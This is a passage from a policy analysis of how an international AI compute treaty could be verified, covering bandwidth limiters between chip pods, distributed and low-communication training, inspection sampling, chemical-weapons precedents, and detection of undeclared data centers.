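Limits built into the chips would be the hardest to remove. O'Gara and colleagues propose that chips encrypt everything they send to one another, and that a regulator control which chips receive the decryption keys. The H100 can already encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, but its NVLink ports would probably need similar hardware. Without it, chips could occasionally challenge one another to prove their identity, which is less secure. An operator might bypass the chip-to-chip links by sending data through the main processor, though this would be slower.

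For a treaty that must cover existing chips, a separate limiter at the edge of each pod looks like the most practical choice, but nobody has shown that it would withstand a determined government. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned 18-month project to test such equipment on two eight-chip H100 servers. A government-funded research institute will choose the attacks without showing Lucid its plan, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. Lucid says nobody knows how to scale the equipment from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and expects the number of devices and the checks on their installation to be the hardest part.

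## How separate sites could be joined for training

A government that leaves the treaty can remove its bandwidth limiters and reconnect its sites. Even while the treaty holds, some kinds of training can run between sites over connections far slower than a data center's internal network, and reinforcement learning can use even slower ones. Putting sites far apart delays reconnection but does much less to prevent training that hardly needs fast connections.

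### Reconnecting sites after leaving the treaty

Pods in one hall are easy to reconnect because they already share power and cooling. In Scher and Thiergart's design, the owner would only have to flip the switch on each pod's outside connection. If the treaty had required owners to remove the fast network, they would have to buy it again, but it costs little compared with the chips. A thousand pods of 128 H100s would cost about $4 billion at 2025 prices. At the data rate in the Llama example, about 60 large network switches could join them, for roughly $1.2 million plus cables and optical parts.

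Distant sites would need long-distance fiber to train a model together. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a 2025 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates what a very large network of this kind would require. In its scenario, 4,800 km of fiber connects data centers beside 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States. Together the data centers would draw 10 gigawatts and complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of the largest run at the time, in about 100 days.

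Such a run would update the model about 1.8 million times, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each update. Epoch AI allows the sites an extra 5 percent of that time, about a quarter of a second, to exchange gradients. A signal crosses 4,800 km of fiber in 24 milliseconds, a tenth of that allowance. The rest is for transmitting the gradient of a model with 72 trillion parameters, which requires a connection of 6 million Gb/s between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

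The whole network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying fiber and the rest is for switches. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and the chips would cost another $150 billion.

Smaller models need much less bandwidth between sites. The traffic depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the number of chips, because each site can average its own gradients first and send one combined copy. By Epoch AI's method, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 23,000 Gb/s between two sites. Each of the 120 fiber pairs in the study's design carries about 51,000 Gb/s.

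A government might therefore not have to dig if an unused pair of fibers already ran between its sites. Companies already use such "dark fiber". WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an announcement from a data storage company, describes two data centers that work as one cluster, connected by 83 km of dark fiber. The connection carries 136,000 Gb/s, enough to send Llama's whole gradient in a twentieth of a second.

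Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips in two data centers about 1,000 km apart, at over 96 percent of the speed it got from one data center. It now sells the equipment and, in *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric*, recommends it to customers who have outgrown a single site. Google, Cisco and the chipmaker Marvell are also working on networks that span regions, according to Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026).

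A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore have to deal with fast links that already exist. If it only required owners to disconnect them, distant sites would be almost as easy to rejoin as pods in one hall. If it required owners to remove the optical equipment at each end, a government leaving the treaty would have to replace it but could reuse the fiber. Distance would cause a long delay only where no fiber exists. Epoch AI expects permits for construction across state lines to be complicated, but a national government in a hurry could waive its own permits.

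### Training over ordinary connections

Ordinary data parallelism is too slow to be practical over the internet because the copies of the model exchange gradients after every batch. In a second study, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years over typical home connections.

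Low-communication training makes these exchanges rarer and smaller. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own data for many batches. It then sends the total change in its weights since the last exchange. A second optimization step combines the changes from all sites into a new shared copy, and the cycle repeats. The copies usually drift apart only slightly between exchanges, so the average of their changes still improves the model. Sites can also send only the largest changes and round them coarsely. Each site adds what it left out to its next message, so that information is delayed rather than lost.

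Google DeepMind researchers demonstrated the basic method, DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), in 2023. Their sites could train for up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one in a single data center, though nobody has tried anything close to that.

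The largest completed run of this kind seems to be Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part, and at least 70 participants did at some point. About 17 contributed to an average round, most using a single server with eight B200 chips. The chips spent about 94.5 percent of the time computing, compared with 82 percent in INTELLECT-1, a 2024 internet run with a much smaller model.

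Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a conventional data center on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. Llama 2 did better on most of the other tests, and the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the training method reduced quality. Covenant-72B is a clearer improvement over earlier models trained over the internet. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent on the same test, and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, scored 24.2 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Still, Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, judges that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

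In the original DiLoCo, every site had to wait for the slowest one, and a breakdown at one site could stop them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a newer Google paper, describes a method that lets each site continue at its own pace. A central program collects changes to the model from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to changes from sites that have processed more data. A site that fails can rejoin later. The method also worked with two generations of Google chips in one run, so older chips that would otherwise sit idle can contribute.

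Google used this system to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary on Google DeepMind's website (Douillard 2026), reports that the regions needed connections of only 2 to 5 Gb/s, which data centers can often get without building anything new. Training ran more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s, compared with 198 Gb/s for ordinary training. The models' average test scores were almost the same, at 64.1 and 64.4 percent.

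In mid-2026 the company Macrocosmos tried to train a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, split among chips in five American data centers so that no participant had to hold all of it (Cruz, *Orion-100B*). Training ran at about 65 percent of the speed the same chips would have reached in one place. Macrocosmos stopped after two days to save money. By then the model had been trained on about a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B, so the run tested the system but did not produce a useful model.

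The table compares these runs with MIRI's training ceiling. The FLOP estimates use a common rule, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| Training run | Parameters | FLOP | Compared with a ceiling of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 6% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 29% |
| Google's test on a trillion tokens (2026) | 5 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 3% |
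| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48% |
| Orion-100B (2026, stopped early) | 100 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 0.07% |
| Largest conventional runs of 2025 | Unpublished | 5 × 10^26 | 500 times the ceiling |

Covenant-72B would have needed only about twice as much computation to break MIRI's ceiling, 20 times as much to reach a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, and about 2,000 times as much to reach the 10^27 FLOP that Miotti and Aguirre propose. How seriously low-communication training threatens a treaty therefore depends on the ceiling. The danger is almost present under the lowest of these ceilings, but is still an extrapolation under the highest.

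Epoch AI thinks the extrapolation is technically plausible. Developers have not yet combined all the known ways to save bandwidth, and Epoch expects enough of the combinations to work for training at the scale of today's largest models, though some will fail. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also find that their method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but they tested this only up to 9 billion parameters. Their results for clusters of more than a million chips come from simulated hardware failures, while their real experiments used thousands of chips.

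The supply of chips is a bigger obstacle for the groups that train over the internet today. Their largest runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for conventional runs. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because small companies and volunteers would struggle to gather enough computing power. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is too small for the frontier but 20 times MIRI's ceiling.

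This reassurance does not apply to a treaty between governments, because a state with hundreds of thousands of chips at declared sites has no need to recruit volunteers. The inter-pod limit is what constrains it, and none of these experiments shows that training would work under a strict one. The Covenant participants could upload at about 110 Mb/s, and Google's regions had 2,000 to 5,000 Mb/s, compared with the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart suggest. The experiments do show that distant sites can train together without special cables, so a treaty would still need a limiter.

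Sites below the threshold in MIRI's draft are exempt and have no limiter. MIRI found that such sites could together exceed the draft's training ceilings, so it added the memory limit. Each Covenant participant would have had to declare its chips under the draft, because one server with eight B200s exceeds both the speed and memory limits.

### Reinforcement learning across sites

Many recent gains in AI have come from reinforcement learning on models that have already finished their main training. During reinforcement learning, chips mostly generate text, as they do in serving. The text consists of attempts at a problem, which a program then scores, and the chips that generate these attempts don't need to exchange gradients.

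A site that only generates attempts sends little data. An attempt of 10,000 tokens, at two bytes each, takes up 20 KB. In an ordinary training run with a 32-billion-parameter model, a site would have to send a 64 GB gradient after every batch, as much data as about three million such attempts. A generating site also has to receive new weights, but they need not arrive immediately. According to Epoch AI, developers often let the sites use weights that are two to five updates old, so that the chips can keep generating while newer weights are being sent.

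Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, showed in 2025 that reinforcement learning can be done over the internet. Its INTELLECT-2 run used over 800 scattered machines to generate attempts for an existing model with 32 billion parameters. These machines did four times as much computing as those that updated the weights, partly because the developers discarded sets of attempts that were all equally good or equally bad, which teach the model nothing. Prime Intellect later did a larger run, INTELLECT-3, but at a single site. The evidence for reinforcement learning across sites is therefore thinner than for ordinary training, and it comes from a medium-sized model.

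A cap designed around pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, works poorly for runs like INTELLECT-2. The cap separates training from serving by how much data leaves a pod, and by that measure about four-fifths of the computing in such a run would look like serving. The remaining fifth needs a fast network, but it may fit inside a single pod, where a limit on traffic between pods has no effect. Scher and Thiergart say that their work focuses on pretraining and that later stages may need their own rules. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported that governments should still be able to track who is training frontier models, but that a shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder.

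How a treaty counts FLOP also matters more here. If inspectors count only the computation that updates the weights, a run like INTELLECT-2 could use five times as much in total as the ceiling seems to allow, or 5 × 10^23 FLOP under MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23. If they also count the computation that generates answers for training, they have to know which of a pod's answers went into training and which went to customers, and they cannot determine this from the traffic alone.

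Drafters have a better opportunity to restrict reinforcement learning where weights enter a pod. A company that serves an unchanged model loads it once, whereas reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of new versions. At 1 Mb/s, a single copy of the INTELLECT-2 model would take about six days to arrive, so the slow link would be a serious obstacle. However, operators could bypass it through the fast connection they would use to load models. The checked loading server that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest could prevent this if it forwarded only versions that inspectors had approved. A loose limit on incoming data would do little harm against ordinary low-communication training, but it is riskier against reinforcement learning unless someone checks what comes in.

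Approval of new model versions would have to be quick, since companies improve their models often and MIRI's draft allows modest amounts of further training. Inspectors would also need to know where each version came from, which would bring back some of the intrusion that a network cap is supposed to avoid.

### Distance, memory, equipment and the number of chips

Using hundreds of separate buildings would be a large burden for the small benefit that distance provides on its own. Distance gives more warning after a government leaves the treaty only if no usable fiber already connects the sites, and it barely affects low-communication training or reinforcement learning.

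Memory limits are more effective against low-communication training, because most versions require every site to hold a complete copy of the model. Cruz points out that the participant with the least memory then limits the model's size. Orion-100B avoided this restriction by splitting the model, which made training somewhat slower, so a memory limit makes large models harder to train across small sites but does not rule them out. It has less effect on reinforcement learning with medium-sized models. The weights of INTELLECT-2 take up 64 GB, a twentieth of the memory MIRI would allow an exempt site. The largest open models, such as Kimi K3, would exceed that allowance.

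Barnett adds that governments could lower the size limit for exempt clusters, though this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. He thinks advances in distributed training are difficult to reverse, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research on them. Such restrictions would cover a lot of ordinary engineering. Google, for example, is interested in these methods partly because it wants to reuse old chips and keep training when hardware fails.

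A treaty could also have inspectors store or register the switches and optical parts that join sites at high speed. Epoch AI's network of 23 sites would need about 5,500 switches, few enough to count. Storing this equipment would delay a government that wanted to reconnect its sites, but a country that makes its own could replace it quickly. Low-communication training also uses the same equipment as the rest of the internet, which no government will give up.

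Reducing the total number of chips slows training however the sites are joined, because a run still needs the same amount of computation. At 50 percent utilization, a million H100s could match the largest runs of 2025 in six days, 100,000 would need two months, and 10,000 would need 19 months. Limiting the size of each site does not reduce the total. At the end of 2025, the largest data centers held less than 2 percent of the world's AI chips, which Epoch AI counted as 15.7 million H100-equivalents.

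For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than data centers. MIRI likewise relies on governments locating a very large share of existing chips when its agreement begins, so that few remain for use outside it.

A treaty that permits serving cannot reduce the number of chips very far. DeepSeek needed 2,224 H800s to handle its busiest hours in February 2025. Those chips, which compute about as fast as H100s, would take seven years to match the largest training runs of that year, but only about five days to reach MIRI's ceiling on training compute.

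## Declaring and inspecting many small sites

A treaty that permits serving leaves millions of chips in use. Inspectors have to know where the chips are and how their owners have connected them, and the cost of inspection depends mainly on how many sites they have to visit.

### What owners would declare

MIRI's draft gives each government 120 days after the treaty takes effect to locate its covered chip clusters, bring them into declared facilities and register them with the treaty's technical body. For each cluster, the register lists the location, the type and number of chips, serial numbers where they exist, and the connections between the chips. Governments update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues base this step on older treaties. The naval powers exchanged lists of their capital ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and START I included a classified agreement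 to exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of strategic weapons.

To enforce a pod limit, inspectors would need a fuller declaration. The table shows what it could contain.

| Item | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|
| Address, building and room | Maps, satellite images and visits |
| Owner, operator and tenants | Sales records from manufacturers and distributors |
| Chip models, quantities and serial numbers | Sales records and a count on site |
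| Memory | The manufacturer's rating for each chip model |
| Diagram of the network inside each pod | Tracing the cables |
| All outside links, including storage and maintenance lines | Tracing the cables and reading telecom contracts |
| Power supply and usual draw | Electricity meters |
| Models served | Comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights with an approved list |
| Planned changes | Comparing the next visit with the notice given |

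Chips fail too often for a quarterly register to stay accurate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use, based on Meta's record of training Llama 3. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have a failure about every 16 days. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million AI chips, which would have about 9,700 failures a day.

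MIRI's draft requires 14 days' notice and official approval for any planned transfer of chips. Many failures do not require a new chip, but if one in ten did, the technical body would have to approve almost a thousand small deliveries a day. A declared stock of spare chips at each site would avoid most of this work. Broken chips would have to stay on the register, because the draft treats them as working until officials certify their destruction.

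### Large sites first

Registering every cluster at once would overwhelm inspectors, so MIRI suggests starting with the largest and offers two timetables. In the notes to the treaty text, first published on If Anyone Builds It, owners declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and sites with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. An appendix to the later paper sets stricter deadlines: day 1 for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, day 10 for those above 1,000, day 100 for those above 100, and two years for the rest.

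The stricter deadlines closely track the time each cluster would need to break the treaty. At the speed MIRI assumes, 10,000 H100s reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days and 100 reach it in 117 days. Under the slower timetable, a site with 100,000 H100s could finish more than 80 forbidden runs before its ten-day deadline. If the ceiling were 10^27 FLOP, the same site would need almost four months for one run, so a ten-day deadline would be soon enough.

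The stricter timetable works only if governments have found the large sites before the treaty takes effect, because officials would go to the biggest data centers on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips. The two-year allowance for the smallest clusters contradicts the 120 days in the treaty text, so drafters would have to choose one. MIRI admits that a staged schedule gives governments more opportunities to hide chips.

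Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until someone installed them at a declared site, and each company along the way would document the handover. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The number of new chips made should then equal the number at declared sites, in exempt groups and on a list of destroyed chips.

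### A visit, step by step

Inspectors visiting a pod of 128 H100s, which fill 16 servers, would first compare the chips' serial numbers with the register. In a pod this small, they could open every server. At a site with 1,250 servers they would check a random sample, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. If 13 of the servers were empty shells, opening about 260 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

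A label is easy to forge, but an H100 also contains a secret cryptographic key, so an inspector could check the chip's identity by giving it a random number to sign. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the key would withstand an attack by a determined government. The count shows that the declared chips are present. Inspectors also learn from it how much computing power the company has, which a rival could use to estimate how many customers the company serves.

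Next, the inspectors trace every cable and compare the result with the declared diagram. Each server has nine network cards, so the pod has 144 cards to check, plus the ports that staff use for maintenance. The check shows that the pod is no larger than declared, at least on that day. It also reveals how the company divides work among its chips, which few companies publish.

Switches, network cards and cables can be faster than they look. Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring the supply of approved low-speed equipment for tampering, and inspectors could take a few random parts away for laboratory tests. Companies that design their own equipment would object to a foreign laboratory taking it apart. Ansari considers ordinary data center inspections possible today, but cites an auditing framework that describes the strictest kind, with short-notice visits and destructive hardware tests, as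 not yet feasible.

The search for undeclared links has no clear stopping point, because inspectors are trying to show that none exist. They would look for radio equipment, cables behind walls and fiber in ducts meant for water or power. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking that a data center has no hidden rooms where undeclared chips could run. That check is probably easiest during construction and hardest in an old office building with a pod in the basement. Foreign inspectors would also learn where the locks and cable routes are, which would help a saboteur.

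These steps check the site only on the day of the visit, and a technician can unplug an illegal cable in seconds. For the weeks before, inspectors depend on the limiter's log, which records how much data passed in each direction and when the fast link was open. A competitor could also learn from the log how demand rises and falls through the day. To protect this information, the limiter could report only whether traffic stayed within the limit and keep the detailed figures in a sealed store on site, in case of a dispute. Inspectors cannot use the log to detect a forbidden run inside a single pod or traffic on a cable that bypasses the limiter.

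Before leaving, the inspectors check and replace the seals on the server cabinets and the limiter, and look for gaps in the camera footage. Intact seals and continuous footage suggest that nobody has opened the equipment since the last visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear facilities this way, with more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras. Cameras pointed at chips and cables instead of the staff's screens reveal little confidential information.

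Companies will also care about who sees the results. The technical body in MIRI's draft must protect commercial secrets, but it must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A Japanese company's network diagrams would therefore reach both governments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns that even a site's location or capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. The MIRI draft allows more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, but concedes that other parties may find this unfair.

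### Checks between visits

Inspectors could also monitor sites remotely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that detect tampering and report their readings over a network. These devices could show that a pod had suddenly begun sending far more data, but not what it was computing.

Inspectors would learn more from a record of all the site's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that would sit on the lines between the site and the outside world, hash the traffic, and send only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of what the device sends, so the operator could confirm that it sends nothing else. The operator would keep the underlying data and have to submit it for a rerun at a secure facility only when the inspectors pick its hash at random.

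The number of random checks needed to find a false record depends on the share of records that are false, not on how much traffic the site handles. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

A cheater could still hide a little information in a model's answers, because reruns do not always reproduce them exactly. The paper estimates this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips would leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A pod of 128 chips running at the same speed per chip could leak only about 26 kilobits per second, and would need a month to send one compressed update for Llama 3.1 405B.

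So far the design exists only on paper and in a slow software simulation. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But the device cannot record a link that bypasses it, so every site with a device would also need cameras, seals and visits.

### How many visits are enough

In pods of 128, the world's 20.2 million AI chips would fill about 158,000 separate sites. At 10,000 chips per site, they would fill about 2,000. Suppose that the owners of 100 small sites have secretly joined them. If inspectors choose sites at random, their chance of visiting at least one of the 100 is:

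chance = 1 − (1 − visits ÷ sites)^(joined sites)

Inspectors need about 4,700 visits for a 95 percent chance of finding a link. They need about 41,000 if only 10 sites are joined, and about 470 if 1,000 are joined. These figures assume that an inspector who visits a joined site always finds the link. If inspectors miss half of the links, they need 9,300 visits instead of 4,700.

Inspections would need only a small staff. If a visit takes two inspectors two days, including travel, a pair can make about 100 visits a year, and 94 inspectors can make 4,700. Speed is the harder problem, because if all the chips were H100s, 100 joined pods would reach MIRI's ceiling in 22 hours, and the inspectors would make about 12 visits in that time.

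Joining more pods makes a violation easier to find, but it also finishes the run sooner, and the two effects cancel out. The chance of catching the cheaters in time therefore depends on the training ceiling and the number of visits a year, not on how many pods they join. The table assumes that joined pods run at full speed. Slower links between them would lengthen the run and give inspectors more time.

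| Training ceiling in FLOP | Chance of reaching a joined site before the run ends, at 4,700 visits a year | Visits a year for a 95% chance | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.7% | 1.9 million | 38,000 |
| 10^25 | 7% | 190,000 | 3,800 |
| 10^27 | 99.9% | 1,900 | 38 |

Random visits alone would be almost useless for enforcing a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but very effective for enforcing one of 10^27. A visit after a violation might still find evidence in the logs. That possibility could deter a company, but it would matter less to a government that already had the model it wanted.

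### What other inspectors have managed

New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At that rate, 4,700 visits would take about 260 years. But New START covered only a few dozen sites on each side, so inspectors could visit a good share of them each year.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent because it covers several thousand commercial plants that make ordinary products but could be adapted to make weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, selected 169 of these plants for inspection in 2019 (OPCW, 2020) and budgeted for 162 inspections in 2021 and 110 in 2022 (OPCW, 2023). If 4,000 plants were eligible, 162 visits would cover about 4 percent, slightly more than the 3 percent of small AI sites that 4,700 visits would cover.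 An AI treaty could therefore use a similar sampling rate but would need almost 30 times as many inspections.

The OPCW chooses which plants to inspect by weighted lottery. A formula scores each plant by its number of production units, its output, its main products, and whether it makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons. Within each country, the OPCW then divides the plants it has never inspected into thirds by score. According to an OPCW presentation, a fifth of inspections go to plants inspectors have already visited. Of the rest, 85 percent go to the top third, 10 percent to the middle and 5 percent to the bottom. The top third therefore gets roughly 70 percent of all inspections (OPCW 2022).

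Weighting the lottery helps only if cheaters cannot control their sites' scores. If the 100 joined AI sites were all in the top third, inspectors using this lottery would need about 2,300 visits for a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one. They would need about 39,000 if the sites' owners knew the formula and kept them in the bottom third. A treaty that ranked sites by power use or traffic would have to choose the sites for a large share of visits purely at random.

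Politics also affects who gets inspected. The current method dates from 2011 and replaced an interim one that was to last until governments agreed on a permanent method (OPCW, 2011). The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) limits inspections in the United States to 20 a year for these plants and one other category combined. It also limits them to two a year at any single plant, so after the second inspection the owner knows that no inspector will return that year.

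When a country reaches its limit, the remaining inspections go to other countries (OPCW, 2019). Countries with many plants therefore get fewer visits than they would under random selection. If an AI treaty had the same limit of 20 visits a year and one country had half of the small sites, the 2,300 visits needed there would take more than a century.

Two other features of the chemical system would work badly for AI. NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, receives at least 120 hours' notice of an inspection at an ordinary chemical plant, which is enough time to remove a cable. NACWC also says that a plant generally has to exceed the declaration threshold tenfold before inspectors may visit. If declarations started at 16 H100-equivalents, the same ratio would start inspections at 160, so inspectors could not visit a pod of 128 H100s.

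It is hard to tell how much the chemical inspections have achieved. In 2015 the OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection and announced that the four plants it had just visited were complying (Diplomat Magazine, 2015). Clean results could mean that inspections deter cheating, that few companies want to cheat, or that cheaters avoid declared plants. Investigations of chemical attacks, rather than random factory visits, revealed that Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013.

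When a log or camera points to a site, inspectors need a way to go there. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. But each inspection needs the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modeled this procedure, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council vote to stop it.

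### Few large sites or many small ones

MIRI would rather gather the chips into few places. Under its plan, data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, with added monitoring. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips to a larger facility, perhaps in return for payment or cheap electricity. Having fewer sites would make permanent supervision realistic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. At that rate, 2,000 AI sites would require about 4,000 inspectors, and 158,000 sites would require 316,000.

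Spreading the chips out has advantages too. A single pod trains slowly, so a missed violation at one site does limited harm. Scattered chips are also harder to attack, though MIRI counts this as a drawback. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that concentrating chips would make it easier to destroy those of a country that kept violating the treaty, and the later version of the draft refers to disabling them. A government that feared such an attack could refuse to gather its chips.

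Scher and Thiergart favor a compromise between the two, with small pods and slow links inside a large declared site. A site with 10,000 chips would hold 78 pods of 128. If two resident inspectors can check a pod in half a day, they can check each one about five times a year. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, they would have a 72 percent chance of finding joined pods before a run ends. If the same 4,000 inspectors traveled among 158,000 separate buildings, the chance would be 27 percent. With a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, the chance would be over 99.9 percent for resident inspectors and 96 percent for traveling ones.

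Besides sampling, resident inspectors could answer an alarm within minutes and search deliveries. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles similarly watched the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, and could weigh vehicles and sometimes X-ray them. Resident inspectors could also have some of each pod's work rerun, as a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would require. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, where this kind of access would be hardest to negotiate.

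The compromise shortens the warning time because the pods are already in one building. If the owner reconnected all 78, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, 10^25 in 12 days and 10^27 in about three years. With the lowest ceiling, inspectors would have to raise the alarm and governments respond in little more than a day. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. That would stop a company whose government wanted to enforce the treaty. If the government had ordered the reconnection, the inspectors could only report it. With a ceiling of 10^25 or higher, their report would arrive before the run was finished.

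## Finding sites that were not declared

A company or government that wanted to break the treaty could keep inspectors away from a site by leaving it off the register. The chance that anyone would find the site depends mainly on its size, and the training ceiling determines how big it has to be. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, a hidden site would need about 16,000 H100s to finish a forbidden run in two years, which makes it a large data center. It would need only 16 if the ceiling were 10^24 FLOP, and those fit in one server cabinet.

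### What satellites and electricity records can find

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling equipment is the best outward sign of a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 study describes how this sign weakens as sites get smaller. The table combines their findings with the time each site would need to reach the lowest and highest proposed training ceilings, under MIRI's assumptions about speed.

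| Site in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Other buildings that have it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large ones | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings | 4 months | 320 years |

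A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of its building. The chips need only about 2,000 square meters. Among US commercial buildings, 43 percent of those larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside. A pod of 128 H100s in its own building would be close to this scale.

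The figure of 10 MW comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are a small sample, and a program that could recognize half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but does not establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Still, the evidence about cooling equipment, which is independent of Clymer's program, also suggests that smaller sites are harder to find.

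Finding the right photograph to check is also harder than recognizing a data center in it. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that its searches of public sources may miss many sites below 100 MW because no news story or database mentions them.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 MW. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much around the clock, but inspectors could plausibly visit every candidate. A steady load of 100 kW would not distinguish a site from millions of American businesses. Even if other records narrowed the list to a million buildings, and 100 of them were secret sites, inspectors would have to search about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Most searches would disturb an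 innocent business. Utilities would also have to share their records, and a site with its own generator would not appear in them.

More efficient chips will make the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing speed per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the capacity of a 10 MW site would grow from 10,000 H100-equivalents to about 41,000 in three years, enough to reach even a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in less than ten months. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a data center that already runs 20,000 H100-equivalents on 16 MW, or about 12,500 for every 10 MW.

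All these sizes assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Treaty researchers had also worried about underwater sites. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude that a rich government could train a large model underwater if it accepted great cost and delay, but would more likely choose a site underground or disguised as ordinary industry. Satellites are most likely to notice an underwater site during construction and maintenance. They may not get this chance with a small site on land, because its owner can put the chips in an existing building.

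### Why MIRI is more hopeful about medium-sized sites

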